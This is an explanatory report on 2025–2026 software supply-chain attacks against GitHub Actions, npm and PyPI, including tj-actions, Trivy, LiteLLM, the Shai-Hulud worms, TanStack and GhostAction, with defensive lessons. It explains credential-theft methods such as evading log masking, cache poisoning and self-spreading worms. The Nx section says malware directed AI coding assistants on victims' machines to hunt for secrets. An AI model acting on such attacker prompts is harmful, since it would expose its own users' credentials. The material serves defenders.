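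One of those secrets was the personal access token of a second maintainer, who also worked on reviewdog, a project that automates code review. The first maintainer replaced their own stolen token on March 21, after GitHub contacted them about suspicious activity. By then, the attackers had been able to use it for 15 weeks.

### From reviewdog to tj-actions

At 18:42 UTC on March 11, the attackers used the reviewdog maintainer's token to move the "v1" tag of reviewdog/action-setup to malicious code. By 20:31 the tag pointed to clean code again.

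The attackers left few traces. They had prepared the code in a fork. GitHub lets anyone refer to a fork's commits through the original repository, so the attackers didn't have to add anything to reviewdog's own history. GitHub's audit log also doesn't record tag changes for organizations on its free plan. Reviewdog's maintainer at first thought the attackers might have got in because the project automatically invited contributors to join and gave those who did permission to change its code.

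The malicious code reached tj-actions through a nested dependency. A build job in the changed-files repository used another action, tj-actions/eslint-changed-files, which ran reviewdog/action-setup. The malicious code took the personal access token of a tj-actions bot account that had write access to the changed-files repository.

The attackers first used this access against a project of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Then, at 16:57:45 UTC on March 14, they moved all the tags of changed-files to one malicious commit. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, counted 361 tags. Workflows that referenced the action by tag now got the same malicious code, whichever version they specified. The commit carried the name of Renovate, a bot that many projects use for routine updates.

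All three stolen credentials were personal access tokens, and two of them gave access to a repository other than the one that stored them. If the SpotBugs jobs had used only the GITHUB_TOKEN, which is limited to one job and one repository, the attackers couldn't have waited three months to use it or used it to move from SpotBugs to reviewdog.

### How secrets got into the build logs

The altered action downloaded a script that read the runner's memory, picked out the entries marked as secrets and printed them in the job's log. GitHub's log filter would have blanked out the secrets in plain text, but the script first encoded them twice in Base64, a standard way of writing data as ordinary characters. Anyone who could read the log could then decode them.

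Wiz saw no sign that the action also sent the secrets to an outside server, so a thief had to read the log. Anyone could do that if the repository and its logs were public. The danger was much smaller for private repositories, whose logs were visible only to people with access. Private projects still had reason to replace their secrets, because an intruder who already had access could have read the logs too.

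Gil and colleagues couldn't explain why attackers who had spent months hiding their activity then printed the secrets in public logs. GitGuardian (2025) argued that the attackers probably couldn't collect secrets from so many logs quickly, and thought they might have been after one particular repository.

### How StepSecurity noticed

StepSecurity's Harden-Runner tool monitors the network connections of build jobs. On March 14 the tool flagged a connection to an address outside the workflow's normal traffic, where the altered action was fetching its script, according to Sharma (2025), in *Harden-Runner detection*. By about 17:00 UTC the company had confirmed that most versions of changed-files were malicious. It put the start of the attack at about 16:00, an hour earlier than both Esler and Gil and colleagues did, so its times may be approximate.

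The download may have been the attackers' main mistake. Three days earlier, they had written their reviewdog code directly into an installation script, so it didn't need to download anything. Nobody reported that change until March 16, when the independent researcher Adnan Khan worked backward from tj-actions.

GitHub took changed-files offline on March 15, at about 10:30 UTC according to Wiz and 14:00 according to Sharma. The malicious version had been available for 17 to 21 hours. Workflows that depended on the action couldn't download it until GitHub restored a clean copy that evening.

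CISA issued an alert and updated it on March 19 and March 26. It told organizations to find every project that had used changed-files between March 12 and midday on March 15, or the reviewdog action during its two hours on March 11. The March 12 start date is two days before the attackers moved all the tags, which allows for the possibility that they had already used changed-files more selectively. CISA also told organizations to search the logs of public projects for exposed secrets, including encoded ones, and replace those secrets immediately. It listed five other reviewdog actions that the attackers might have altered.

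### Why 23,000 repositories became 218

According to early reports, more than 23,000 repositories used the action. Endor Labs, a software security company, later found that 218 of them, about 1%, had leaked secrets.

Endor Labs found 5,416 repositories that referred to the action, according to Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories*. Of these, 614 ran the workflow in question during the attack, and 218 of those printed secrets. That is 4% of the repositories that referred to the action and 36% of those that ran the workflow during the attack.

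Timing therefore limited the damage more than anything else. Nearly nine in ten of the repositories ran no relevant job in that period. March 14 was a Friday, and the malicious version was available mostly overnight and into Saturday, when many projects are quiet. Some of the remaining projects had pinned the action to a commit hash, and others had run their job before the attackers moved the tags.

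Pinning the action to a commit protected only a minority of workflows. GitGuardian examined six months of changes to workflow files that mentioned the action, across about 14,000 repositories, and only 30% of the changes pinned it. It found signs of the theft in 276 workflow runs, though in 15 of these the job had no secrets to steal.

Most of what leaked was also of little use. Of the 603 secrets GitGuardian counted, 466 (77%) were GitHub's temporary job tokens. In Raywood's *Breached GitHub Data May Only be Short-Lived Access Tokens*, Endor Labs researcher Henrik Plate explained that a thief would have to use such a token while the workflow was still running. The other 137 secrets were more dangerous and included Amazon cloud keys, Docker Hub credentials, GitHub personal access tokens and credentials for cloud.gov, a hosting platform for US government agencies. When GitGuardian tested the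 secrets, it could confirm that only 1% still worked, a sign that most owners had responded quickly.

The figure of 218 is nevertheless a minimum, because it leaves out private repositories, whose logs outside researchers can't read. It may also miss public projects that rightly deleted their logs before anyone checked them. GitGuardian found 256 runs, in 237 repositories, whose logs were already gone.

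The figure also excludes secrets that the attackers took through reviewdog. Gil and colleagues mapped the public projects that depended on reviewdog/action-setup, directly or through other actions, and found nearly 160,000 at the third level of dependency. Most of those projects probably never ran the malicious code, but the attack could have spread to them, so a count of leaking repositories can understate the risk. Endor Labs thought the attackers were probably looking for ways to alter the packages that open-source projects publish, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Tj-actions Supply Chain Attack Traced Back to Single GitHub Token Compromise*. With one working publishing token, they could have reached everyone who installs a package.

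### Trivy, March 2026

Trivy, made by Aqua Security, checks programs and container images for known vulnerabilities. Thousands of projects run it in their build jobs. Trend Micro notes that a hijacked scanner is especially dangerous because scanners need to read so much of the system they inspect.

The Trivy attack began with a badly configured workflow, as the SpotBugs attack had. In late February 2026, attackers used the workflow to steal a privileged access token from Trivy's repository. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) calls the theft a "Pwn Request", the usual name for an attack through `pull_request_target`.

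Aqua disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but the attackers kept some access. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says only that the replacement "was not fully comprehensive". BoostSecurity thought it highly likely that Aqua had never replaced the stolen token. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* instead says that Aqua didn't revoke all the old credentials at once. The replacement took a few days, and an attacker with one token that still worked could have used it to steal the new secrets as Aqua created them.

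On March 19 at about 17:43 UTC, the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, the GitHub Action that runs Trivy, to malicious commits. They did the same to all seven tags of a related action, setup-trivy. They also used an automated Aqua account to release a malicious version of the Trivy scanner, 0.69.4.

The altered action stole secrets and then ran the normal scan, so the job produced its usual results. On GitHub's runners, it read secrets from memory, as the tj-actions code had. On companies' own machines, it searched more than 50 places where programs commonly keep passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a server whose address was a misspelling of Aqua's. If that failed, it tried to create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and leave the encrypted file there.

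The attackers had also disguised the commits more carefully than those in the tj-actions attack. Each carried the author, date and description of the genuine version it replaced. There were still signs of forgery, such as commits dated 2021 or 2022 that followed directly from one made in March 2026. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags, perhaps because the attackers had locked them after moving them.

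Aqua says it had identified and contained the attack by about 20:38 UTC, less than three hours after it began. But according to its own list of exposure times, users could still download the malicious scanner for another hour, and the altered trivy-action until 05:40 the next morning, almost 12 hours after the attackers had changed it. On March 22 the attackers returned, published two more malicious Trivy images on Docker Hub and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Aqua found no sign that they had affected its commercial products, which it builds separately from the open-source project, with different credentials.

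The malicious code contained the name of TeamPCP, a criminal group known for attacking cloud systems. Aqua warned that the name could be a false clue, but thought TeamPCP's involvement was plausible because the code resembled the group's earlier tools.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy on CircleCI to check their code for security problems, but they didn't specify which version the job should install. A malicious version ran during a scan and copied the credentials that LiteLLM used to publish its software.

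On March 24 at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published LiteLLM version 1.82.7 on PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon afterward. They uploaded both directly, without changing LiteLLM's source code or using its build process. PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three weaknesses that made the theft possible. All the build steps shared one environment, so the Trivy security scanner could read the publishing credentials. Those credentials were long-lived, and the job installed Trivy without pinning its version. Removing any one of these weaknesses would probably have stopped the attackers. For instance, a scanner running in a separate environment would have had no access to the publishing token.

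The developers also had some warning. Aqua published its first guidance for Trivy users on March 20. By March 22 it was telling them to replace every secret that an affected job could reach, but LiteLLM's publishing credentials still worked on March 24.

The malicious versions of LiteLLM searched for secrets, including cloud keys, database passwords and keys to AI services, and sent them to an address that looked like LiteLLM's. Version 1.82.8 included a file that ran whenever Python started, so according to SOCRadar (2026), the theft could happen even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM. Many victims may not have known they had installed LiteLLM, because other AI tools, such as MLflow and CrewAI, could install it automatically.

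LiteLLM's *Security Update* says customers who ran its official Docker image were safe because the image pinned its dependencies to specific versions. Anyone who installed the library during those 40 minutes without specifying a version could have gotten the malicious one.

### The data that surfaced in August

In August 2026, two security companies reported on a large collection of files from these thefts. CloudSEK (2026) said it had identified 434,000 software pipelines and more than 2,500 organizations that "may have been potentially affected". Hudson Rock (2026) described a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files. It traced 118,829 of the records, each copied from a build runner, to 2,488 corporate internet domains.

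CloudSEK's count of pipelines is suspiciously close to Hudson Rock's count of files. A pipeline can run many times and produce many files, so 434,000 is probably the number of stolen files. Hudson Rock's figures average about 48 records for each organization it identified.

The number of organizations is more meaningful, but it isn't a confirmed count of victims. CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that its data came from confidential sources and consisted of stolen files and logs it believed were from the campaign. It didn't collect evidence from the organizations. It matched files to owners mainly by machine names and the email domains of people who had changed the code. This method could wrongly attribute an outside project's runner to a company because an employee contributed to the project under a work address. CloudSEK itself called for independent verification, according to SC Media's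 *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026).

The true number could also be higher. Hudson Rock linked just over a quarter of the files to a company. GitGuardian (2026) points out that many records contain no email address, domain or machine name, so nobody can warn their owners.

It is also unclear how much of the data came from LiteLLM. The malicious versions were available for only 40 minutes, which seems short for so many records. SOCRadar says the exposure began before those versions were released, and Hudson Rock calls the collection "LiteLLM/Trivy data". Some of the data may therefore have come from the altered Trivy scanner five days earlier.

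The organizations named in the data include Cisco, Samsung, Amazon Web Services and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*. A company's presence in the data suggests that the attackers copied secrets from one of its build jobs or computers, but doesn't show that they entered its other systems. Hudson Rock said it had notified more than 250 organizations within a few days, about a tenth of those it had identified.

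### What had changed in a year

In 2025 the secrets appeared in logs, which mostly endangered public projects and let their owners see exactly what had leaked. In 2026 the malicious code sent encrypted copies to the attackers' server, so private projects were just as exposed, and victims couldn't tell from the logs what the thieves had taken. Some victims may have learned of the theft only when the archive surfaced in August.

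Defenders reacted faster. The altered changed-files action was available for at least 17 hours, trivy-action for 12, the malicious scanner for just over three, and LiteLLM for less than one hour. The comparison is imperfect because different organizations had to remove the code in each case. A fast response also has limited value, because popular software can run on thousands of machines in 40 minutes.

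Prevention had improved much less. GitHub had let administrators enforce pinning since August 2025, but attackers still successfully attacked Trivy's users by moving version tags. Such a rule wouldn't have saved LiteLLM, because it installed Trivy on CircleCI, outside GitHub's control, where its developers had to pin the version themselves. The danger of the trigger that exposed SpotBugs had been public knowledge for years, yet a similar mistake exposed Trivy, a project run by a security company.

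Long-lived credentials were the most damaging failure. In the tj-actions attack, most of the leaked tokens expired when the job ended. LiteLLM could have had the same protection from PyPI's existing trusted publishing feature, which gives each release a temporary credential. Dholakia and Jaff began moving to it after the attack. They also pinned LiteLLM's GitHub Actions, and they planned to run tests, scans and publishing in separate environments and to wait before adopting new versions of third-party software.

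These changes didn't cover every credential. In October 2026, an attacker distributed another malicious version of LiteLLM after getting in with a key that the company had accidentally published in May and never revoked (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

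## How did stolen developer credentials come to spread malware by themselves?

In September 2025, malware known as Shai-Hulud began spreading from one npm package to another without an attacker directing each step. When someone installed an infected package, the malware stole any npm publishing token it found on the machine and used it to publish infected versions of other packages. Some of the tokens that helped it spread had leaked three weeks earlier, in an attack on users of a build tool called Nx. Attackers released several successors to Shai-Hulud over the following year.

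### Nx, August 2025

Developers use Nx to build and test large JavaScript projects, and install it about 6 million times a week. On August 26, 2025, attackers used a stolen npm token to publish malicious versions of Nx and several related packages. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the Nx team's account, traces the theft to a workflow that checked the titles of proposed changes.

The workflow used `pull_request_target`, the trigger that had exposed SpotBugs, and inserted each title into a command without checking it. Nx's runner would therefore execute any commands an attacker put in a title. According to the project's advisory in the vulnerability database OSV, someone reported the flaw, but the developers didn't see how it could expose secrets, because the title workflow had access to none.

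The workflow did have a GITHUB_TOKEN, though, and in Nx's repository that token could change code. GitHub had made read-only tokens the default for new repositories in February 2023 but left older repositories as they were. The attackers used the token to create a branch in which their script replaced one of Nx's build scripts. Then they started the publishing workflow on that branch. That workflow had access to the npm token, and their script copied it.

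Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* dates the flaw to August 21. The researcher Adnan Khan tweeted about it that evening, and the Nx team tried to undo the change the next day. But attackers could still reach the faulty workflow, and they exploited it on August 24.

The malicious packages contained a script that npm ran automatically after installing them. The script collected GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys, environment variables, cryptocurrency wallets and the settings of AI tools. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) reports that it also tried to use AI coding tools already on the victim's computer, including Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q, to help with the search. A coding assistant can often read the same files as the developer who runs it, so the attackers could ask it to look for valuable files instead of listing every location in advance. Strumpflohner describes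 this only as an attempt, and it's unclear how much the AI tools found that an ordinary search would have missed.

The malware then used the victim's GitHub login to create a public repository in the victim's account and upload the stolen data there. The attackers therefore didn't need their own server to receive the data, but anyone else could download it too. TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* puts the total at more than 1,400 repositories and 20,000 files. GitHub disabled the repositories after about eight hours, which Wiz considered long enough for the attackers and others to have copied them. More repositories kept appearing afterward.

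npm removed the malicious packages after four hours. The attackers had used each victim's credentials only to publish the stolen data, so the malware didn't spread to other packages.

### How Shai-Hulud copied itself

The Shai-Hulud attacker used npm tokens from the Nx leak, according to a security researcher's notes on the attack, *Shai-Hulud* (ramimac.me, 2025). The researcher also suspected the attacker of using leaked GitHub tokens to get more npm tokens.

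Suppose a developer who maintains five libraries installs an infected package. The package's install script searches the developer's computer and finds the npm token the developer uses to publish. The malware logs in to npm with this token, looks up which packages the developer maintains, adds a copy of itself to them and publishes them as new versions. Other developers install these versions, perhaps through an automatic update, and the malware searches their computers in turn. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the same sequence and notes that the attacker doesn't have to do anything to keep it going.

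The malware also took GitHub tokens and keys for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services. It sent the stolen credentials to a web address and uploaded them to a public GitHub repository named "Shai-Hulud". The web address soon stopped working because its free plan accepted only 100 requests, but some of the credentials remained visible in GitHub workflow logs.

GitHub, which owns npm, learned of the worm on September 14. It reported in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* that it had removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked new uploads that contained the worm's known markers. The block stopped the worm from spreading itself, because a stolen token was no use to it if npm rejected the infected package. But an attacker could get past the block by changing the code to remove those markers.

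CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) also gives a figure of more than 500 packages, which the agency took from security companies. CISA told organizations to replace all developer credentials immediately and to pin their npm packages to versions released before September 16.

### The second version, November 2025

A new version spread mostly within a single day, November 24. It ran before a package finished installing instead of afterward, so it could steal secrets even if the installation then failed. It also put the stolen data straight into public GitHub repositories instead of relying on an outside web address.

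If the malware found no GitHub token on a victim's machine, it searched GitHub for a repository of data stolen from an earlier victim and took a working token from it. It then used the earlier victim's account to publish the new victim's secrets. A company's secrets could therefore appear in the GitHub account of an unrelated victim.

This makes the number of repositories a poor guide to the number of victims. The security company mnemonic's *Advisory* reports more than 25,000 repositories. Datadog Security Labs estimated that the data came from over 500 GitHub users in over 150 organizations, which it called a lower bound.

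GitGuardian analyzed 20,649 of the repositories, and Security Boulevard's *Shai-Hulud 2.0* (2025) reports its results. GitGuardian found 294,842 copies of 33,185 different secrets, and 3,760 of those secrets still worked when it tested them. It also counted 1,700 infected versions of 754 packages. About a fifth of the infected machines were GitHub runners, so the worm reached both build jobs and developers' own computers.

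The new version could also install a back door. If it found a suitable GitHub token, it registered the infected machine as a runner, so that an attacker could later send the machine commands through GitHub. GitGuardian had seen no real attempt to use the back door by November 27.

Postman, which makes tools for testing the interfaces between programs, published a clear account of how the worm passed through the company. Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* dates the infection of packages from AsyncAPI, a separate project, to 16:03 Pacific time on November 23. Five hours later, Postman's build service started a routine automated job that used those packages. The repository lacked a proper lockfile, a list of the exact package versions to install, so the job downloaded the infected versions.

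The job had access to an npm token that could publish many of Postman's packages. For 17 of them, Postman hadn't turned on a setting that requires two-factor login and rejects tokens. Within 15 minutes, the worm had published three infected versions of each. A proper lockfile would probably have kept the worm out of this build. The npm setting would have stopped the worm from spreading further, but it could still have stolen the job's other secrets.

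Postman's staff noticed the unusual publishing about three hours later and revoked the bot account's tokens within another half hour. They removed 13 packages themselves, but npm's rules did not let them remove the other four because other public packages depended on them. Chehab says the infected versions were available for about six hours, but the timeline in the same account suggests that the last four were available for nearly 11.

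### TanStack, May 2026

On April 29, 2026, attackers began a campaign they called "Mini Shai-Hulud", which infected packages on npm and PyPI, according to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. The campaign's best-documented victim is TanStack, a project that makes JavaScript libraries for building websites. On May 11, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages without stealing an npm token.

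TanStack had no such token to steal because it used trusted publishing, in which its release workflow logged in to npm with a short-lived identity token. The attackers needed to run their own code inside that workflow, and TanStack's *Postmortem* describes how they did.

They started with a different workflow, which measured how much a proposed change would add to the size of the libraries. It used `pull_request_target` and ran code from outsiders' forks. Its author had seen the danger and tried to limit the job to read-only access. But the job could still write to the repository's cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded files so later jobs don't have to fetch them again. GitHub uses a separate credential for the cache, so the read-only setting didn't apply to it. The release workflow used the same cache.

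At 11:11 UTC the attackers added malicious code to a proposed change, and the size-measuring job ran it. By 11:29 GitHub had saved the altered files in the cache. Two minutes later the attackers removed their code from the proposal, closed it and deleted the branch. A maintainer who looked at the proposal afterward would have seen an empty change, but the altered files were still in the cache.

Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated bug fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the cached files and ran the attackers' code, which read the identity token from the runner's memory. The attackers had copied the memory-reading code from the tj-actions attack, including a comment crediting the source. At 19:20 their code used the token to upload the first set of malicious packages directly to npm. Another routine change triggered a second release job, which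 published the rest six minutes later.

The tests failed in both jobs, so GitHub skipped the step that was supposed to publish the packages. TanStack considered this lucky. If the tests had passed, the attack would have been harder to notice and might have gone on for hours longer.

Outside researchers reported the malicious packages about half an hour after the first upload. TanStack had no alerts of its own for unexpected releases. The npm rule that had hindered Postman also prevented TanStack from withdrawing most of the packages, so it had to wait for npm's staff to do so.

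The packages contained a worm that spread much like the earlier ones. It sent what it stole through the file service of an encrypted messaging app, so there were no public repositories for researchers to count. OpenAI and the French AI company Mistral were among those affected. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, Wiz found that the credential-stealing part didn't work in the infected Mistral and UiPath packages because the malware reassembled its own code incorrectly.

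The malware ran on the build machines of Grafana Labs, a monitoring software company, at 19:21 UTC, about a minute after the first upload. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company replaced the credentials it believed had leaked but missed one. On May 14 an attacker used that credential to start copying all of the company's repositories, and the next day demanded a ransom. Grafana Labs didn't pay. It found no sign that the attacker had entered customers' production systems, and the outside investigators it hired found no evidence of tampering in the code it delivers to users.

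### What valid provenance proves

The malicious Nx packages lacked provenance, the signed record of where a package came from, because the attackers had published them with a stolen token instead of through Nx's build process. The Nx team could tell from the missing provenance that the packages were fake, but this didn't protect users, because npm installs packages with or without provenance.

The SANS Internet Storm Center calls the TanStack attack the first documented npm attack to distribute malware with valid provenance at SLSA Build Level 3, a demanding standard for build security.

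The attackers published with the release job's own identity token, so they didn't have to forge anything. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) confirms that they used TanStack's legitimate identity and did not modify the release workflow.

A valid record therefore proves which repository and workflow a package came from. The security company HeroDevs makes the same point about TanStack, where the repository and workflow were both correct. The record doesn't prove that the code is safe, that the job used only clean files, or that the intended step published the package. TanStack noted that trusted publishing doesn't include a review of each release, so any code that runs in the workflow can publish.

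Provenance still helps against a thief who has a publishing token but can't get into the build process. If npm had refused any Nx release without provenance, the August 2025 attack would have failed at the last step. Nx has since added provenance checks to some of its own tools and requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor. That approval addresses the weakness TanStack identified, but only if the approver notices something wrong with the release.

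### Miasma, June 2026

On June 1, 2026, attackers published infected versions of at least 32 packages belonging to the software company Red Hat. They had used an employee's hijacked GitHub account to add code to Red Hat's repositories, according to OffSeq's *Four coordinated npm supply chain campaigns active in May–June 2026*. Unit 42 found that this bypassed code review. The project's own build process then published the packages, again with authentic provenance, according to Securitricks' *Preinstall to persistence* (2026). Red Hat confirmed the compromise. The number of infected versions rose from about 64 to nearly 95 after a further wave, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Supply Chain Crisis* (2026).

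The worm in these packages, called Miasma, was derived from TeamPCP's earlier code and soon reached other publishers. StepSecurity found it in a package from Vapi on June 3, and then in a larger group of packages. In that larger group, the worm no longer used install scripts, which security tools usually monitor. StepSecurity traced the credentials stolen in that wave to a single GitHub account with 236 repositories. A related worm called Hades, which ran whenever Python started, infected about 19 PyPI packages in its first wave, according to GitGuardian.

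The automation left maintainers almost no time to react. On June 24, attackers took over one npm account and used it to update more than 20 package versions in under three seconds, according to ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026), which relays findings from Microsoft.

On June 9 an unknown person published what appeared to be Miasma's complete source code. The security company Dataminr found that the worm targeted 15 AI coding agents, more than the three that Wiz had named in the Nx attack. Dataminr also says that 73 Microsoft repositories on GitHub were disabled because of the worm.

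The table compares the four worm attacks. The repository figures measure different things, so they can't show which attack was largest.

| Attack | Date | Entry point | Packages | Repositories | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud | September 2025 | Stolen npm tokens, some from the Nx leak | More than 500, according to GitHub | 36 named "Shai-Hulud" confirmed by ramimac.me | Total unknown |
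| Shai-Hulud 2.0 | November 2025 | Infected packages, including AsyncAPI's | 754, in 1,700 versions | More than 25,000 holding stolen data, according to mnemonic | 33,185 different secrets in the 20,649 repositories GitGuardian analyzed |
| TanStack (part of Mini Shai-Hulud) | May 11, 2026 | Altered files in the release workflow's cache | 42, in 84 versions | None counted; the data left through a messaging app | Total unknown |
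| Miasma | June 2026 | A Red Hat employee's GitHub account | 32 from Red Hat and 57 others, according to Dataminr | 73 Microsoft repositories disabled; 236 in one account linked to stolen credentials | Total unknown |

The package counts are more reliable, because npm keeps a public list of what people publish. But they are a poor measure of harm, since a package with a few dozen users counts the same as one with millions. The TanStack compromise had the fewest infected packages in the table, yet it led to the theft of all of Grafana Labs' repositories.

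### TeamPCP and the arrests

Security companies attribute Mini Shai-Hulud to TeamPCP, the group also suspected of the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks. It is less clear who made the earlier worms. The journalist Brian Krebs links TeamPCP to Shai-Hulud in general, but when the November version appeared, mnemonic found no confirmed attribution for it.

TeamPCP may not be a single organization. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, calls it "a peer community of individually-skilled actors, with one clear center of gravity" (Krebs, *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia*, 2026).

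The group also encouraged strangers to use its methods. In May 2026 the source code of a recent version of the worm appeared online, and TeamPCP soon announced a $1,000 prize for whoever carried out the largest attack with it. The group scored entrants by the number of downloads of the packages they infected, and offered to buy any valuable access they gained. Unit 42 says copycats have made it harder to tell which later attacks were TeamPCP's own.

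On August 27, 2026, Australian police announced charges against two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, over their alleged roles in the group. They face 14 charges between them (Vicens, *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking*, Reuters, 2026). At the press conference, an FBI official called one of them the group's alleged leader, while the Australian police commander alleged only that both were members (transcript in *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement*, ramimac.me, 2026).

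Police estimated that the malicious code had potentially compromised more than 1,000 organizations and enabled the theft of more than 500,000 credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data. They put the victims' repair costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

These figures probably don't describe the worms alone. The FBI official tied the arrests to TeamPCP's attack of March 2026, the month of the Trivy and LiteLLM thefts. The police estimate is well below the 2,500 organizations in CloudSEK's report on those thefts, and it isn't a count of confirmed break-ins either. Police didn't say whether the 500,000 credentials included duplicates. Each secret in GitGuardian's November data appeared about nine times on average, so the number of different credentials could be far smaller.

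The police figures may also rise. Officers seized 100 terabytes of data from one address and expected to identify more victims from it, and the FBI was investigating other suspects in several countries.

The first arrests in the case did not include everyone using this kind of malware. Pluto Security's *The Fall of TeamPCP* describes Miasma's operators as a separate group unaffected by the arrests. Microsoft had also found a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud in more than 400 npm packages from unrelated publishers. The source code of both worms had been public since the spring and early summer, so other attackers could keep using it.

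## What can an attacker do to a company's builds with one stolen GitHub token?

An attacker who steals a GitHub token with write access to a repository can usually steal the repository's build secrets. The attacker adds or changes a workflow, and GitHub runs it with the secrets the company has stored. Attackers used this method in several large campaigns between September 2025 and November 2026. In the largest, wfx-loot, the attacker tested stolen access on 61,764 repositories and ran secret-stealing code in about 1,800 of them, or 3%.

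### From writing code to reading secrets

After someone saves a secret, GitHub never displays it again, even to the repository's owner. But workflows can use it, and a workflow is an ordinary file in the repository. According to GitHub, a job can read a secret only if its workflow names it. This keeps workflows from receiving secrets they don't need, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can write a workflow from naming the secrets they want.

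For example, a company might let a contractor change its website's code without giving them the password to its production database. A thief with the contractor's token can create a branch with a workflow that requests the password. GitHub normally uses the workflow file in the commit that triggered the run, as GitHub (2026) explained when announcing a way to restrict this. The runner therefore receives the password and the thief's code copies it, although nobody at the company has reviewed or accepted the branch.

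Limiting the job's own GITHUB_TOKEN doesn't help either. In the Gheist campaign of 2026, the attackers' workflows gave that token no permissions and could still read the stored secrets.

### Settings that separate the two permissions

The simplest protection is to give each token less access. A read-only token can't be used for this attack, and GitHub requires a separate permission before an access token can change workflow files. But an attacker without that permission can alter a script that an existing workflow runs. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* reports that the wfx-loot attacker sometimes did this, using files with ordinary names such as `update.sh`. Code hidden there can read only the secrets of the job that runs it, which may include a deployment key.

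Many companies require a colleague's review before anyone changes the main branch. This rule alone doesn't protect repository secrets, because an attacker can run a workflow from a new branch. A rule that requires only passing automated tests is weaker still. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the wfx-loot script could forge passing results.

A better defense is to move important secrets into a protected deployment environment. According to GitHub, a job must satisfy the environment's rules before it can read the secrets. The company can require a person to approve the job, or it can restrict the environment to certain branches. If only jobs on the main branch can read the database password, and changes to that branch need a colleague's review, a job on the thief's new branch can't get the password.

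An environment without such rules offers little protection. One version of the Gheist tool listed each repository's environments and ran a job for each. GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans allow required reviewers only in public repositories, so a company needs a more expensive plan to require approval for private code. Pro and Team customers can still restrict a private repository's environments by branch.

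### GhostAction, September 2025

On September 2, 2025, an attacker used a maintainer's account to add a workflow called "Github Actions Security" to FastUUID, a Python library that LiteLLM depends on. The workflow sent the project's PyPI publishing token to an outside server. GitGuardian (2025) discovered the workflow three days later and found similar ones in 817 repositories, added through 327 hijacked accounts. It counted 3,325 leaked secrets and named the campaign GhostAction.

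The attacker first read each project's genuine workflows to learn the names of its secrets. Anyone who can read the workflow files can see these names, but not the values. The attacker then wrote a workflow that requested those secrets by name.

PyPI froze the FastUUID project on September 5, and GitGuardian found no malicious release. Developers confirmed that attackers were already using AWS keys and database credentials stolen from other victims.

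When GitGuardian began warning the projects, 100 of the 817 had already undone the change. GitGuardian managed to leave warnings in 573 of the others. On September 9 the attacker added about 500 more malicious commits, mostly to the same repositories and to only 14 new ones, so some of the stolen credentials evidently still worked after the first discovery.

### GhostAction's return in 2026

A year later, GitGuardian found GhostAction workflows in 772 public repositories belonging to 373 users and organizations. The workflows dated from August 31 to September 30, 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026).

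A much larger wave began on October 7. By October 9, the security company Socket had identified more than 500 accounts that had added the workflow to tens of thousands of repositories. On October 8, the attacker used developer Henry Wu's account to reach 318 repositories in 16 minutes. One belonged to Uber, and Wu could still change it because he had originally written the project. Poireault (2026), in *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos*, notes that some of the affected repositories had been inactive for a decade. The attacker was probably working through everything each account could reach instead of choosing valuable targets.

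The new workflow also searched each repository's files and entire history for cloud and AI keys. If a developer had committed a key years earlier and deleted it the next day, the attacker could still find it.

Published counts for this wave differ widely because they measure different things. StepSecurity's figure of 345 repositories covers only two hijacked accounts. The title of Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) says "hundreds", but Socket was reporting tens of thousands by October 9. Poireault reports that the workflow ran in affected repositories, but gives no total.

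### Gheist, September and October 2026

*Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a separate campaign that Wiz began tracking on September 15. The attackers' tool created a branch in every repository a stolen token could reach and added a workflow that printed the secrets, in encoded form, in its own log. The tool then downloaded the log and deleted the run within seconds. Because the download went through GitHub, a company that monitored its runners for connections to unfamiliar addresses, the method that exposed the tj-actions attack, would have seen nothing unusual.

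McCarthy and Ramati recovered more than 13,500 planted branches from more than 850 hijacked accounts. The branches may come from fewer than 13,500 repositories, because two versions of the tool were running in parallel and may have visited some repositories twice.

The Gheist attack failed in public repositories. Since July 2026, GitHub has held any public workflow run it considers suspicious until a collaborator approves it. According to GitHub (2026), the approval must come through a logged-in browser session, so a thief with only an access token can't give it. Every public Gheist run that McCarthy and Ramati checked was still waiting for approval.

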